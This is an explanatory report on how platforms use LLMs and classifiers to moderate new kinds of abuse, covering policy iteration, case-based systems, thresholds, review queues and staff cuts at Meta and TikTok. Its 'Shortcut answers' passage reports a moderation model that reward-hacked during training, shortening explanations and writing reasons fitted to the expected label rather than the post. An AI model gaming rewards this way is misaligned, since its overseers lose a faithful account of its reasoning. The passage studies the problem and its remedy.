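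OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposes using GPT-4 to improve a moderation rule as well as apply it. Policy experts write the rule and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choices, clarify ambiguous wording in the rule and repeat the process until they are satisfied with it. The platform can then use GPT-4 directly or train a much smaller and cheaper model on its labels.

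OpenAI said this cuts the cycle from months to hours, counted from after someone has noticed the abuse and written a first version of the rule. The experts may also fit the wording too closely to their small set of examples, so that GPT-4 agrees with them on those but not on other posts. They would need to test it on fresh examples to find out.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 moderated content worse than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. Lightly trained moderators are a reasonable comparison for new abuse, because nobody has much experience with a rule in its first week.

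In October 2025, OpenAI released two content moderation models, gpt-oss-safeguard, that anyone can download and use with their own policy. They are based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The company recommends the approach for harms that are new or changing, and for platforms that don't have enough examples to train a good classifier.

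OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies to each text. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts, and GPT-5 did so for 43.2%. This measure is strict, because a single error makes the whole text count as wrong. If a model had an independent 86% chance of being right about each of five policies, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

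OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. Newer LLMs may have narrowed the gap. A platform can also use an LLM in the first weeks and switch to a trained classifier once labels have arrived.

LLMs are also too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. For some subjects, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its internal tool examines. If those classifiers miss a new harm, the LLM never receives that content, even if it would have applied the rule correctly.

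### Learning from decided cases

A platform can also define a rule partly through earlier decisions, much as common-law courts follow precedents. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Engineers train a model on past cases and add more every day. The system does not look up those cases when it judges a new video.

The researchers began with 24,562 labelled videos. A large model received each video with its label and wrote a step-by-step explanation of why the label was right. People corrected explanations that made no sense. Engineers trained a smaller model first on the explanations, then on pairs of right and wrong answers.

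On a test of 1,000 videos, 422 of them harmful, the trained model classified 92.4% correctly. Before this training it classified 52.7% correctly, less than the 57.8% it would have scored by calling every video harmless. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only instructions, scored 76.2%. A different model of about the same size, trained on the same cases without explanations, scored 82.3%. The explanations may have helped, though the models also differed in other ways.

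The test was probably easier than ordinary moderation, because borderline videos would have been much rarer than on the platform. The researchers kept only videos on which annotators agreed. They chose the harmless ones from videos that hardly anyone disliked, and the harmful ones from videos with many reports, dislikes or negative comments.

For the daily updates, staff look for videos where the model's classification conflicts with users' reactions. Reviewers decide which was right, and engineers retrain the model on a few hundred of these cases. This is fast, but users have to see and dislike a new kind of video before staff can find it this way. In a live trial, the system checked only videos with more than five reports and stopped promoting those it classified as harmful. User reports fell by 24% in one of Kuaishou's apps and 19% in another.

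Xiaohongshu's system, by contrast, does retrieve old cases. In *Case as Judge*, Lu and colleagues explain how it handles a post:

1. A model called NoteCap summarises the post's text, images, video and sound in a fixed format and keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word.
2. Another model converts the summary into an embedding.
3. The system finds the 16 decided cases whose embeddings are closest.
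4. Each of these cases votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the post. Cases that rely on subtle hints have a stricter limit.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

Sending unfamiliar posts to a person helps catch new abuse, which a conventional classifier would often score low and leave up. This works only if the post is unlike anything in the library. Suppose staff add three examples of a new coded insult, and a post that uses it also resembles five harmless cases. The harmless cases would win by five votes to three, and staff would have to add more examples of the insult or tighten the limits on the harmless cases.

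The researchers compared several methods before and after Xiaohongshu added exceptions to its rule on hostility between men and women. Each method sorted posts into four levels of risk. The table shows average precision across the levels.

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM with the written policy | 50% | 46% |
| LLM with similar cases, labels not updated | 65% | 54% |
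| LLM fine-tuned on the cases | 77% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned LLM with similar cases (Class-RAG) | 79% | 66% |
| Votes from similar cases, labels updated | 85% | 83% |

The LLM given only the written policy did worst, even though it had the new version of the rule. It was a fairly small open model, so a leading model might have done much better. Class-RAG also uses a library that staff can edit, but its precision still fell by 13 points, perhaps because its fine-tuning under the old policy still influenced its answers.

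The voting system reduces the need for new labels only after the platform has collected many. Its library held 40,000 cases, and Xiaohongshu trained NoteCap on another 100,000 annotated posts. A general LLM can apparently replace much of this training. When the researchers used GPT-6.1-sol to write the summaries, the system still caught 92.8% of violating posts, compared with 94.9% with NoteCap. But GPT-6.1-sol's summaries varied from run to run, which changed the five closest cases for about one post in ten.

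The library has no such replacement. The experiment also relabelled familiar posts rather than introducing a new kind of abuse, so it doesn't show how many cases a platform would need to add before the system could recognise a new kind.

### Reinforcement learning on a few hundred labels

In ordinary fine-tuning, engineers give a model a post and the correct label, then adjust the model to make that label more likely. Reinforcement learning gets more out of each label by having the model write many answers for the same post, each with reasoning and a verdict. A program gives each answer a score, called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

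Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three of Meta's moderation tasks. Their version of reinforcement learning judges each answer against the others for the same post:

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

R is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward for that post, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer more likely when its A is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one answer out of four is correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for the correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

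Reinforcement learning on a few hundred labelled examples often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands, and one task needed only 200. Policy staff typically label a few hundred examples before they start to train reviewers, so a platform could in principle have a working detector months before the reviewers had produced thousands of labels.

The method uses computation in place of some of the labels. On one task, the share of violations the model could catch at 90% precision rose from 17% with eight answers per post to 65% with 64, but fell to 55% with 128. On another task, it rose only from 53% to 64% over the same range. The number of examples the model processes between updates also had a large effect. To find good settings, engineers need labelled test data in addition to the few hundred training examples.

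Reinforcement learning also seems to work mostly by making a model produce correct answers more consistently. Liu and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the model could often produce a correct answer within several attempts, and that reinforcement learning raised the chance of a single attempt being correct from 72% to 82%. If a model hasn't learned what a new slur means, it may never produce a well-reasoned answer for training to reward.

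#### The result with 61 examples

The researchers then tested which examples were worth keeping. They started with 677 labelled examples and had an untrained model answer each one six times. On 61 of them, the six answers did not all agree. Training on those 61 alone gave an F1 of 0.88, essentially the same as the 0.87 from training on all 677. The formula helps explain why, since it has little to compare when the model is always right or always wrong on an example.

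Meta had labelled all 677 examples before it selected the 61. The selection doesn't require labels, because a computer can check whether six answers match. A platform could therefore label only the posts on which the model's answers differ, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. The method could also repeat the failure that Silcock and Löwe found when their classifier selected the comments it was least certain about. If an LLM confidently misreads a new code word, all six answers will match and nobody will label the post.

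The F1 of 0.88 is also not a dependable guide to performance, because the best F1 in another experiment with the same model and task was 0.61. The test conditions must have differed, so the comparison between 61 and 677 examples is more informative than either score.

#### Shortcut answers

Rewarding only the correct verdict led to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended work. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it was giving little more than "true" or "false". Its measured rate of factual errors fell only because it made fewer statements that could be wrong. It also learned to write explanations that suited the expected label but were not based on the post.

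Much of the reason to use an LLM for new abuse is that it can handle a post unlike its examples by applying the policy step by step. If it has only learned to guess the label, it may depend on superficial features of those examples, as older classifiers did.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues combined four rewards with equal weight:

R = ¼ × (accuracy + format + length + reasoning)

The accuracy reward depends on the final verdict, the format reward on whether the answer has the expected structure, and the length reward on whether the explanation is neither too short nor too long. For the reasoning reward, another LLM or a person checks the explanation against a list of questions, such as whether it compares two profile pictures as the policy requires. On one task, adding the length and reasoning rewards raised recall from 58% to 71% and precision from 43% to 54%.

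The list of questions is also human guidance, and someone has to write it for each policy. An LLM that checks the reasoning may misinterpret a new expression in the same way as the trained model, and would then reward the mistake.

#### Extreme scores

An LLM that reasons before it answers tends to give scores close to 0 or 1. Its explanation has usually stated the conclusion before it gives a verdict, so the verdict is almost certain to match. The score then measures how well the verdict fits that explanation, and is a poor guide to whether another explanation would have led to a different verdict. If a doubtful joke and an obvious threat both score 0.999, engineers can't set a threshold that removes the threat and sends the joke to a reviewer.

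One remedy is to have the model reason about the same post several times and average the scores. If three attempts give a score near 1 and one gives a score near 0, the average is about 0.75, which reflects the model's uncertainty. In Meta's test, this raised recall at 90% precision by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and more than four attempts brought no clear further gain. Repeated attempts also multiply the computation needed for every decision.

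Changing the format of the answer worked far better. The model gives a first verdict, answers specific questions about the evidence, such as whether the post contains a link, and then gives a final verdict. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. A platform that tested only the model's verdicts, without the questions, would not have noticed that the model could separate many violations from harmless posts.

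### Whether large language models end the label shortage

LLMs come closest to solving the label shortage when a new variant belongs to a harm the platform has already defined. With "caravandals", for example, an LLM could probably infer the insult from the rest of the post. If it could not, staff could add the word and its meaning to the LLM's instructions within minutes. HateGuard's results support this, although GPT-4's training data may have covered the events. Someone still has to notice the word, but the platform doesn't need thousands of labelled posts that contain it.

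The case for doing without labels is much weaker when people have not agreed on what the rule forbids. Labels then also record decisions about difficult cases, and an LLM can't reliably predict a decision that the policy team has yet to make. Its interpretation, even if very consistent, may not be the one the platform wanted. Xiaohongshu's rule on hostility between men and women is of this kind, and the LLM given only the written policy reached 50% precision. TikTok's model also found noticeably more of the sexually suggestive videos once experts had chosen examples for it. Even a perfect model would need some examples like these, although dozens or hundreds may be enough where older classifiers needed thousands.

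Other posts, like the video game recreations of mass shootings that TikTok removed, make sense only to people who know about a recent event. An LLM trained before an attack would probably classify a recreation of it as an ordinary game. Staff can describe the event in the model's instructions, which should work well for details like a slogan or the appearance of a building. This works less well for false claims about an attack in progress, because in the first hours nobody may know which claims are false. More labels would not help much either, since reviewers would be guessing.

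In all of these situations, the platform still needs labels to test the detector. Suppose the detector catches 18 of 20 known violations, a measured recall of 90%. With so few examples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85–93%. When a kind of violation is rare, reviewers usually have to search for that many examples. If they search for a code word they already know, the test will leave out the posts that the detector is most likely to miss.

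## Setting thresholds and dividing decisions between models and reviewers

A new detector may do well on a few dozen test posts and still not be reliable enough to remove content. Before a platform switches it on, engineers have to choose a threshold based on how rare the abuse is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. They also have to decide which posts to send to reviewers, who can read only a tiny share of the total.

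### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a new kind of abuse makes up 100,000 of a billion posts. A detector with 80% recall finds 80,000 of them. If it also flags one in a thousand harmless posts, that adds about a million false alarms, and only about 7% of the flagged posts are abusive. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector can flag only about nine harmless posts in a million.

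| False-positive rate (share of harmless posts flagged) | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 999,900 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 99,990 | 44% |
| 0.0009% | 8,999 | 90% |

Raising the threshold would improve precision but reduce recall, and sending every flagged post to a person isn't practical. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that in December 2021 Meta had around 15,000 reviewers, who checked just over 2 million items a day. If the billion posts were posted in one day, reviewing the ones this detector flagged would take up about half of the reviewers' work.

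A detector's scores can also be misleading if engineers trained it on equal numbers of violations and harmless posts, as they often do when they have few examples. Suppose that 99% of the training posts that score 0.99 are violations, odds of 99 to 1. If the live platform has 9,999 harmless posts for every violation, compared with one in the training data, the odds become 99 to 9,999, and only about 1% of live posts with that score break the rule. A threshold of 0.99 would then remove about 101 harmless posts for each violation at that score.

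### What 50 labelled violations can tell engineers

Few-shot methods reduce the number of labelled examples needed to train a detector, but not the number needed to test it. If a detector catches 40 of 50 labelled violations, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 67% to 89%. Among the 100,000 violations in the example, it could miss anywhere from about 11,000 to 33,000. If the platform has only 50 examples in total and keeps 25 for testing, the range for the same measured recall widens to 61–91%.

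If engineers also use the 50 test posts to choose the threshold, they will pick a value that happens to suit those posts, and recall on other posts will probably be lower than measured.

An ordinary test set is even less useful for measuring false alarms when the abuse is this rare. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would flag none of 10,000 harmless test posts 37% of the time, yet its precision on the platform would be only 44%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.0009%, engineers would need to test about 333,000 harmless posts with no false alarms.

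A trial on live posts, like the one Meta runs before launch, takes much less reviewer time because reviewers check only the posts that the detector flags. If they find that 360 of 400 randomly chosen flagged posts break the rule, precision is probably between 87% and 93%. At a minute a post, that takes less than seven hours. The trial doesn't measure recall, because nobody looks at the posts the detector passed. A platform can therefore know within days how often its new detector's flags are wrong, but still have only a rough idea of how much abuse it misses.

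### Removing, limiting, reviewing or waiting

The choice of action depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, V the harm of leaving a violation up, and W the harm of removing a harmless post. Removal does less expected harm than leaving the post up if

p × V > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + V).

If a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a violation left up, the platform should remove a post only when the probability that it violates the rules is above 80%. For footage of a killing, the platform might judge a missed violation nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, which would lower the threshold to 10%. Few companies would put numbers on these harms, but any threshold implies a ratio between them.

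Limiting a post's reach is useful when the post is too likely to be a violation to leave alone but not likely enough to remove. Suppose leaving up a violation does 1 unit of harm and removing a harmless post does 4. Suppose also that limiting reach halves the harm of a violation but does 1 unit of harm when the post is harmless. The platform then does least harm if it leaves posts alone when the probability of a violation is below 67%, limits them between 67% and 86%, and removes them above that. Staff can easily lift a limit when better evidence arrives, but the author may never notice the limit and so may not appeal.

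Human review makes most sense when the decision depends on context, such as whether someone is quoting a slur to condemn it. Each decision also produces a label, which is especially valuable in the first weeks of a new kind of abuse. But reviewers are still learning the rule during those weeks, and each post they read delays the review of another.

Waiting to remove posts automatically avoids wrongful removals while engineers measure the detector's precision. If it flags 100 posts a day, collecting the 400 that reviewers need for the estimate takes four days, about a tenth of a six-week campaign. That delay may be acceptable for insults, but not for a fraud that empties bank accounts.

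Platforms can combine these measures. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulated moderators that chose among several measures and adjusted the mix as conditions changed. These moderators had the lowest overall losses in both scenarios and helped the platform recover after an outside shock. These results depend on how accurately the simulation represents users' reactions.

Meta tried a more cautious approach on its platforms in January 2025, when it relaxed some rules and cut back automated detection of less severe violations. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half and the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged for most problem areas, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*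 notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the fall in mistakes. Because Meta changed its rules at the same time, the figures don't isolate the effect of less automation.

All of these choices assume that engineers know p. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the posts with a score of 0.8 break the rule. Many detectors are not calibrated, including LLMs that give nearly every post a score close to 0 or 1. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested eight models on chatbot safety data and found that the average gap between a model's scores and the actual frequencies ranged from 3.4 to 18.9 percentage points.

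A detector can get better at separating harmful items from harmless ones without becoming better calibrated. In the same test, a model called Kev gave a harmful item a higher score than a harmless one 83.5% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 93.4% but barely changed the calibration gap, which went from 12.1 points to 11.9. Engineers who replace a detector with a better one may therefore have to set the threshold again.

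### How Meta recalibrates its review queue

Meta originally gave each type of violation a fixed share of its reviewers' time, which didn't adapt when one type surged. It then ranked all posts with a single model, which was more accurate overall but less precise on some types of violation and slow to respond to new ones. The system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe combines the scores of many separate models, including simple handwritten rules and classifiers trained on labels.

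A score of 0.7 from a nudity classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from a hate speech classifier. The system therefore divides each model's scores into ranges and learns from reviewers' decisions how serious the posts in each range turn out to be. It calculates a correction factor for each range:

β = Σxy / Σx²

Here x is a post's score, and y is the severity the reviewer found, which is zero for a harmless post. The predicted severity of a new post is β times its score. Suppose a model gives four posts a score of 0.5, and reviewers find that two are harmless and two have a severity of 1. Then β is 1, and the predicted severity of the next post with that score is 0.5. If a harmless joke later starts to trigger the model and only one in four posts with that score is a violation, β falls to 0.5 and the predicted severity to 0.25.

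The system updates these factors every five minutes and gives older labels less weight. It multiplies each label's weight by a fixed number, γ, for every hour since the post arrived. Avadhanula and colleagues don't give the value, but if γ were 0.99, a label would keep 79% of its weight after a day and 18% after a week. The ranking could therefore respond to a new trend long before engineers retrained any of the models.

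The system gets a severity label for a post only if a reviewer checks it. If it always sent reviewers the posts with the highest predictions, it might never collect the labels needed to show that a new or previously unreliable model had become useful. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who can learn which slot machine pays best only by playing. Meta adds a bonus to β when a model has few recent labels in a score range. Some of the posts the model scored in that range then reach reviewers, and the bonus shrinks as the reviewers' decisions arrive.

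Each post takes the highest severity that any model predicts for it. The system combines this with the post's expected audience:

value of review = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Adding a constant to a post's expected views before multiplying by its severity keeps a very serious post from dropping to the bottom of the queue because few people will see it. If the constant is 20,000, a post with a severity of 10 and 1,000 expected views has a value of 210,000, while a post with a severity of 1 and 100,000 expected views has a value of 120,000. The final order also depends on how fast each post's value is changing, so that reviewers can check a spreading post before most of its audience sees it.

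Meta used the bandit system against racist comments aimed at black footballers after the European Championship final in 2021. The abuse consisted of emojis that are harmless in most other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so staff built a rule that looked for these emojis in posts about football and estimated the tone of each post. The system could test the new rule on a few posts, move the rule's results up the queue if reviewers confirmed them, and lower them again when the wave of abuse ended.

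In a test in August 2021, the new system raised the total value of reviewed content by 13% over the single model, with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the single model would have needed 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new system, the work of roughly 430 full-time reviewers.

Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets during the test because of world events, in the same month that the Taliban took Kabul. The 13% figure therefore excludes the markets where posts were probably changing fastest, and the test doesn't show how the system performs in such a crisis.

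The exploration bonus has no effect on a post that every model scores at zero, because β times zero is zero. Staff first have to add a rule or model that flags such posts.

### How Google Ads reduced the number of LLM reviews

The cost of running LLMs limits how much of the reviewers' work they can take over. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how Google covered 400 million advertising images from 30 days with about 400,000 LLM reviews:

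1. Software selects images that resemble known violations, come from accounts with earlier violations or score highly on older models.
2. It removes duplicates and inactive images, groups similar ones and chooses a representative image from each group.
3. The LLM decides whether the representative breaks the rule.
4. The software copies that decision to nearly identical images.
5. The newly labelled images help to select candidates for the next round.

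Google tested this on its rule against sexual content in ordinary advertising. Copying the decisions doubled the number of images labelled as violations. The whole process labelled about twice as many images as an older model without an LLM, with higher precision. It also helped cut views of image ads that broke the rule by more than 15%.

If the LLM misjudges an image and the platform applies that decision to 500 near-copies, it makes about 500 wrong decisions. The method also saves less on ordinary posts than on advertisements, because advertisers run the same picture many times while people mostly write their own posts.

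The first step can miss new abuse, as can the small classifiers that choose content for OpenAI's internal tool. If the first step passes 20% of a new variant to the LLM, and the LLM recognises 90% of what it receives, overall recall is 18%. A better LLM could raise it to 20% at most.

Sending the LLM a small random sample as well would partly solve this problem. In the example with a billion posts, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 10 posts with the new kind of abuse, which could be enough to alert staff if a rule already covers it.

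Google has also used an LLM to correct wrongful flags. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024) describes how Google selected advertisers whose ads the older classifiers probably flagged too often, then had the LLM judge a summary of each advertiser's content instead of single ads. This method can reduce false alarms, but it can't find advertisers that the older classifiers missed.

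### Meta and TikTok replace reviewers in 2026

In these examples, the LLM mostly adds to what people already do, but in 2026 Meta began to replace human review on a large scale. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps wherever the systems consistently did better than its existing methods, and that it would use fewer outside companies for enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on LLMs and names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied moderators.

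The announcement included results from early tests. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. The systems also found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details. This result is the most relevant to new abuse because no review team had caught any of these attempts before. But phishing is an old category, and Meta doesn't say whether the attempts used new methods.

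Meta considers AI well suited to areas where offenders constantly change tactics, such as drug sales and scams. It says the systems can adapt quickly to new code words and emoji meanings and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It published no test results for either claim. People will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

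By June, LLMs had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% by the end of the year, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) specifies that this applies only to some content formats. The figures count review requests, not jobs, so they don't mean Meta will dismiss 90% of its reviewers. People inside the company told the Financial Times that the main purpose of the change was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies this and says the LLMs do better work.

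TikTok has also cut moderation staff, though it links the cuts to AI less directly. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). In July 2026 it made further cuts to its trust and safety teams, which it described as a reorganisation and did not attribute to AI moderation (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026).

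TikTok planned to create 320 jobs in Dublin, but its workforce there would still shrink by about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The company told Net Influencer that it wanted to move from routine frontline tasks to specialised roles that need more judgement. If the new staff investigate unfamiliar abuse, TikTok could notice it sooner even with fewer people, but it hasn't said how many of them will do this work.

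### Comparing the mistakes of LLMs and people

Meta says that in its latest tests, LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. These are relative figures. Suppose people remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly. If the LLM finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrongful removals, it removes 99 posts correctly and 8.7 wrongly. Precision rises from 90% to about 92%, which is a real gain at Meta's scale, but about one in twelve removals would still be wrong.

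Employees describe the results very differently. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews that the Guardian published in November, in which staff said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts that break no rule. They also said that mistakes had become harder to correct, partly because some teams had lost half their staff and others no longer existed. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points out that users can appeal.

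The Decoder's earlier article *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reported insiders' claims that the LLMs had removed or hidden harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Sources told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of the systems' performance, a claim the company disputes.

The employees know the systems firsthand, but they mostly see cases that have gone wrong, and their jobs may be at risk. Meta chose the tests it reported and has an interest in showing that the change works. The two accounts could both be true, because an LLM's average can improve if it does slightly better in English and other common languages, even while it gets worse in many smaller ones. Meta's statement doesn't include results for individual languages.

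*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate about six times as high. However, the group may simply have heard about more cases, and its totals don't show how many takedowns were mistakes or whether an LLM made the decisions.

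Meta's own precision estimates show no general decline. They were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026. To produce them, people check a sample of removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The estimates cover most of Meta's enforcement, but they don't separate the LLMs' decisions from the rest and they leave out violations that stayed online.

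A good average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period. Meta doesn't say which system had the bug. A faulty system can repeat the same mistake across a platform within minutes, whereas thousands of reviewers make more varied mistakes.

#### What an average hides about new abuse

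New abuse is such a small part of moderation that it barely affects an average. In this invented example, it makes up 1% of the cases in a test:

| Cases | Share of the test | Human error rate | LLM error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar abuse and harmless posts | 99% | 10% | 8.5% |
| New abuse | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| All cases | 100% | 10.1% | 8.8% |

The LLM makes about 13% fewer mistakes than people overall but twice as many on new abuse, where its error rate is 40% and theirs is 20%. If its error rate on new abuse were 10%, its overall rate would fall only from 8.8% to 8.5%. An overall improvement of about 13% therefore doesn't show whether the LLM is much better or much worse than people at recognising new abuse.

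Staff can give an LLM a revised rule in minutes, while reviewers may need weeks of training. But Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, and those decisions can't include abuse that had not yet appeared. Fewer reviewers will also produce fewer human labels for later training.

The employees' complaints don't answer the question either, since they mostly concern harmless posts that the AI removed rather than abuse it missed. A useful test would give people and LLMs the same posts from the first days of several new kinds of abuse, with only the rules that existed at the time. Specialists could label the posts later, once they understood the abuse better. The test would have to include posts that no detector had flagged and report results separately for each language.

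#### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has asked for more evidence of this kind. Its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded to the March announcement within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that safeguards have to keep up with fast-moving crises. They urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

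On 1 October 2026, the Board opened a wider inquiry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked for evidence on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how well LLMs handle images, sound and languages with little training data. It also asked how outsiders could test and audit these systems. The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, based partly on early access to Meta's LLM system. That access is confidential, so the Board may be unable to publish the error rates outsiders would need to check its conclusions.

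## Retraining while offenders change their methods

A detector that works gives offenders a reason to change their methods. Their new posts may not resemble any labelled example, so the platform has to notice the change, collect new labels and retrain the detector. The delay therefore recurs, however well the platform handled the previous variant.

### The attack and defence cycle

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook defended itself against spam, phishing and fake accounts, and divides the contest into four phases:

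1. Attack: the offenders are active and the platform has not noticed.
2. Detect: the platform has noticed but is still preparing a response, which may include training a model.
3. Defend: the response works and the attack has stopped paying off.
4. Mutate: the offenders have realised this and are looking for a way around it.

Attackers control the attack and detect phases, when their main constraints are their own resources and the platform's general limits on activity. The defender controls the defend and mutate phases. Most of the harm happens before the response works, so Facebook tried to shorten the attackers' phases and lengthen its own until attacks were no longer profitable.

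Suppose a scam earns $1,000 an hour while it gets through, and each new version costs $5,000 to prepare. If the attack and detect phases last 12 hours together, the scammers make $7,000 per cycle. Lengthening the other two phases from a total of two days to six cuts their profit from $2,800 a day to about $1,100, but the scam is still profitable. If the platform instead cuts the 12 hours to four, the scammers lose $1,000 on every version.

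Facebook shortened the attack phase with user reports and software that looks for unusual activity. It shortened the detect phase by building a system that could load new models and rules without restarting. It lengthened the defend phase by hiding its response, so that a suspected phisher could still see his own messages while the intended victims could not. To lengthen the mutate phase, it relied on signals that are hard for attackers to change, such as the network address a message comes from rather than its wording.

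In one phishing attack on Facebook, the attackers used a small set of accounts to send links to a page that stole login details. They used each stolen account to send more links, and within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and responded immediately, then reduced the number of messages by improving its response and returning accounts to their owners. The damage from such an attack depends mostly on how quickly the platform notices it, so a model ready a week later is of little use.

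Stein and colleagues argue that speed can matter more than accuracy. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. The argument is strongest for actions that are easy to undo, such as moving a message to a spam folder.

The system is old, but Meta still describes the same pattern in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), where it concludes that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them. After years of pressure, the people behind Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, added several smaller campaigns to their one large operation. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes were being stored for later use as "pre-aged" accounts. If so, account age, a signal that used to be hard to fake, is becoming something offenders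 can buy in bulk.

### Deliberate evasion and ordinary changes in language

Content also changes for reasons other than detection. Chain letters on Facebook changed as people copied and reworded them, and some grew to between 1% and 5% of all communication on the site within minutes. The people who shared them mostly believed them and weren't trying to get past a filter. Software that matched similar wording therefore worked well, according to Stein and colleagues. Slang and the vocabulary of news events also change whether or not a platform has a detector.

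Scammers, spammers and drug sellers react to detection. They can test a post, see whether it stays up and try again. A new political insult may stay in use for years after a classifier learns it, but a drug seller who loses posts because of a particular term has an immediate reason to stop using that term. New labels probably go out of date fastest for abuse where offenders most closely watch what gets removed.

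Coded language usually gives an ordinary word or symbol a second meaning that a small group understands. A platform can't just block the word or symbol, because most people still use it innocently. Sellers who use such a code can't make it too obscure, because new customers have to understand it. They also have to give customers a way to make contact and pay. Contact and payment methods are probably harder to change than vocabulary, so a detector that uses them should stay accurate for longer.

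Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar approach to drug sales. Specialists search by concept rather than by fixed terms to find groups of related posts and accounts, then remove the whole network. They add what they learn to automated systems that look for the network when it returns. This should stay effective longer than a list of words, but Meta doesn't report how long a network stays away.

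Some abusive terms spread through both deliberate evasion and ordinary use. A hostile community may invent a code to avoid moderation, and outsiders may then pick it up without knowing its purpose. A change in wording is probably deliberate if use of one term falls soon after the platform starts to act on it while another term spreads among the same accounts.

### Choosing when to retrain

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. If labels for a new variant arrive at a random time between retrainings, engineers use them half an interval later on average. The table shows the average time from a variant's first post to the retrained model, assuming labels take three weeks and training takes no time.

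| Retraining schedule | Average wait for the next round | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 36 days |
| Every week | 3.5 days | 24.5 days |
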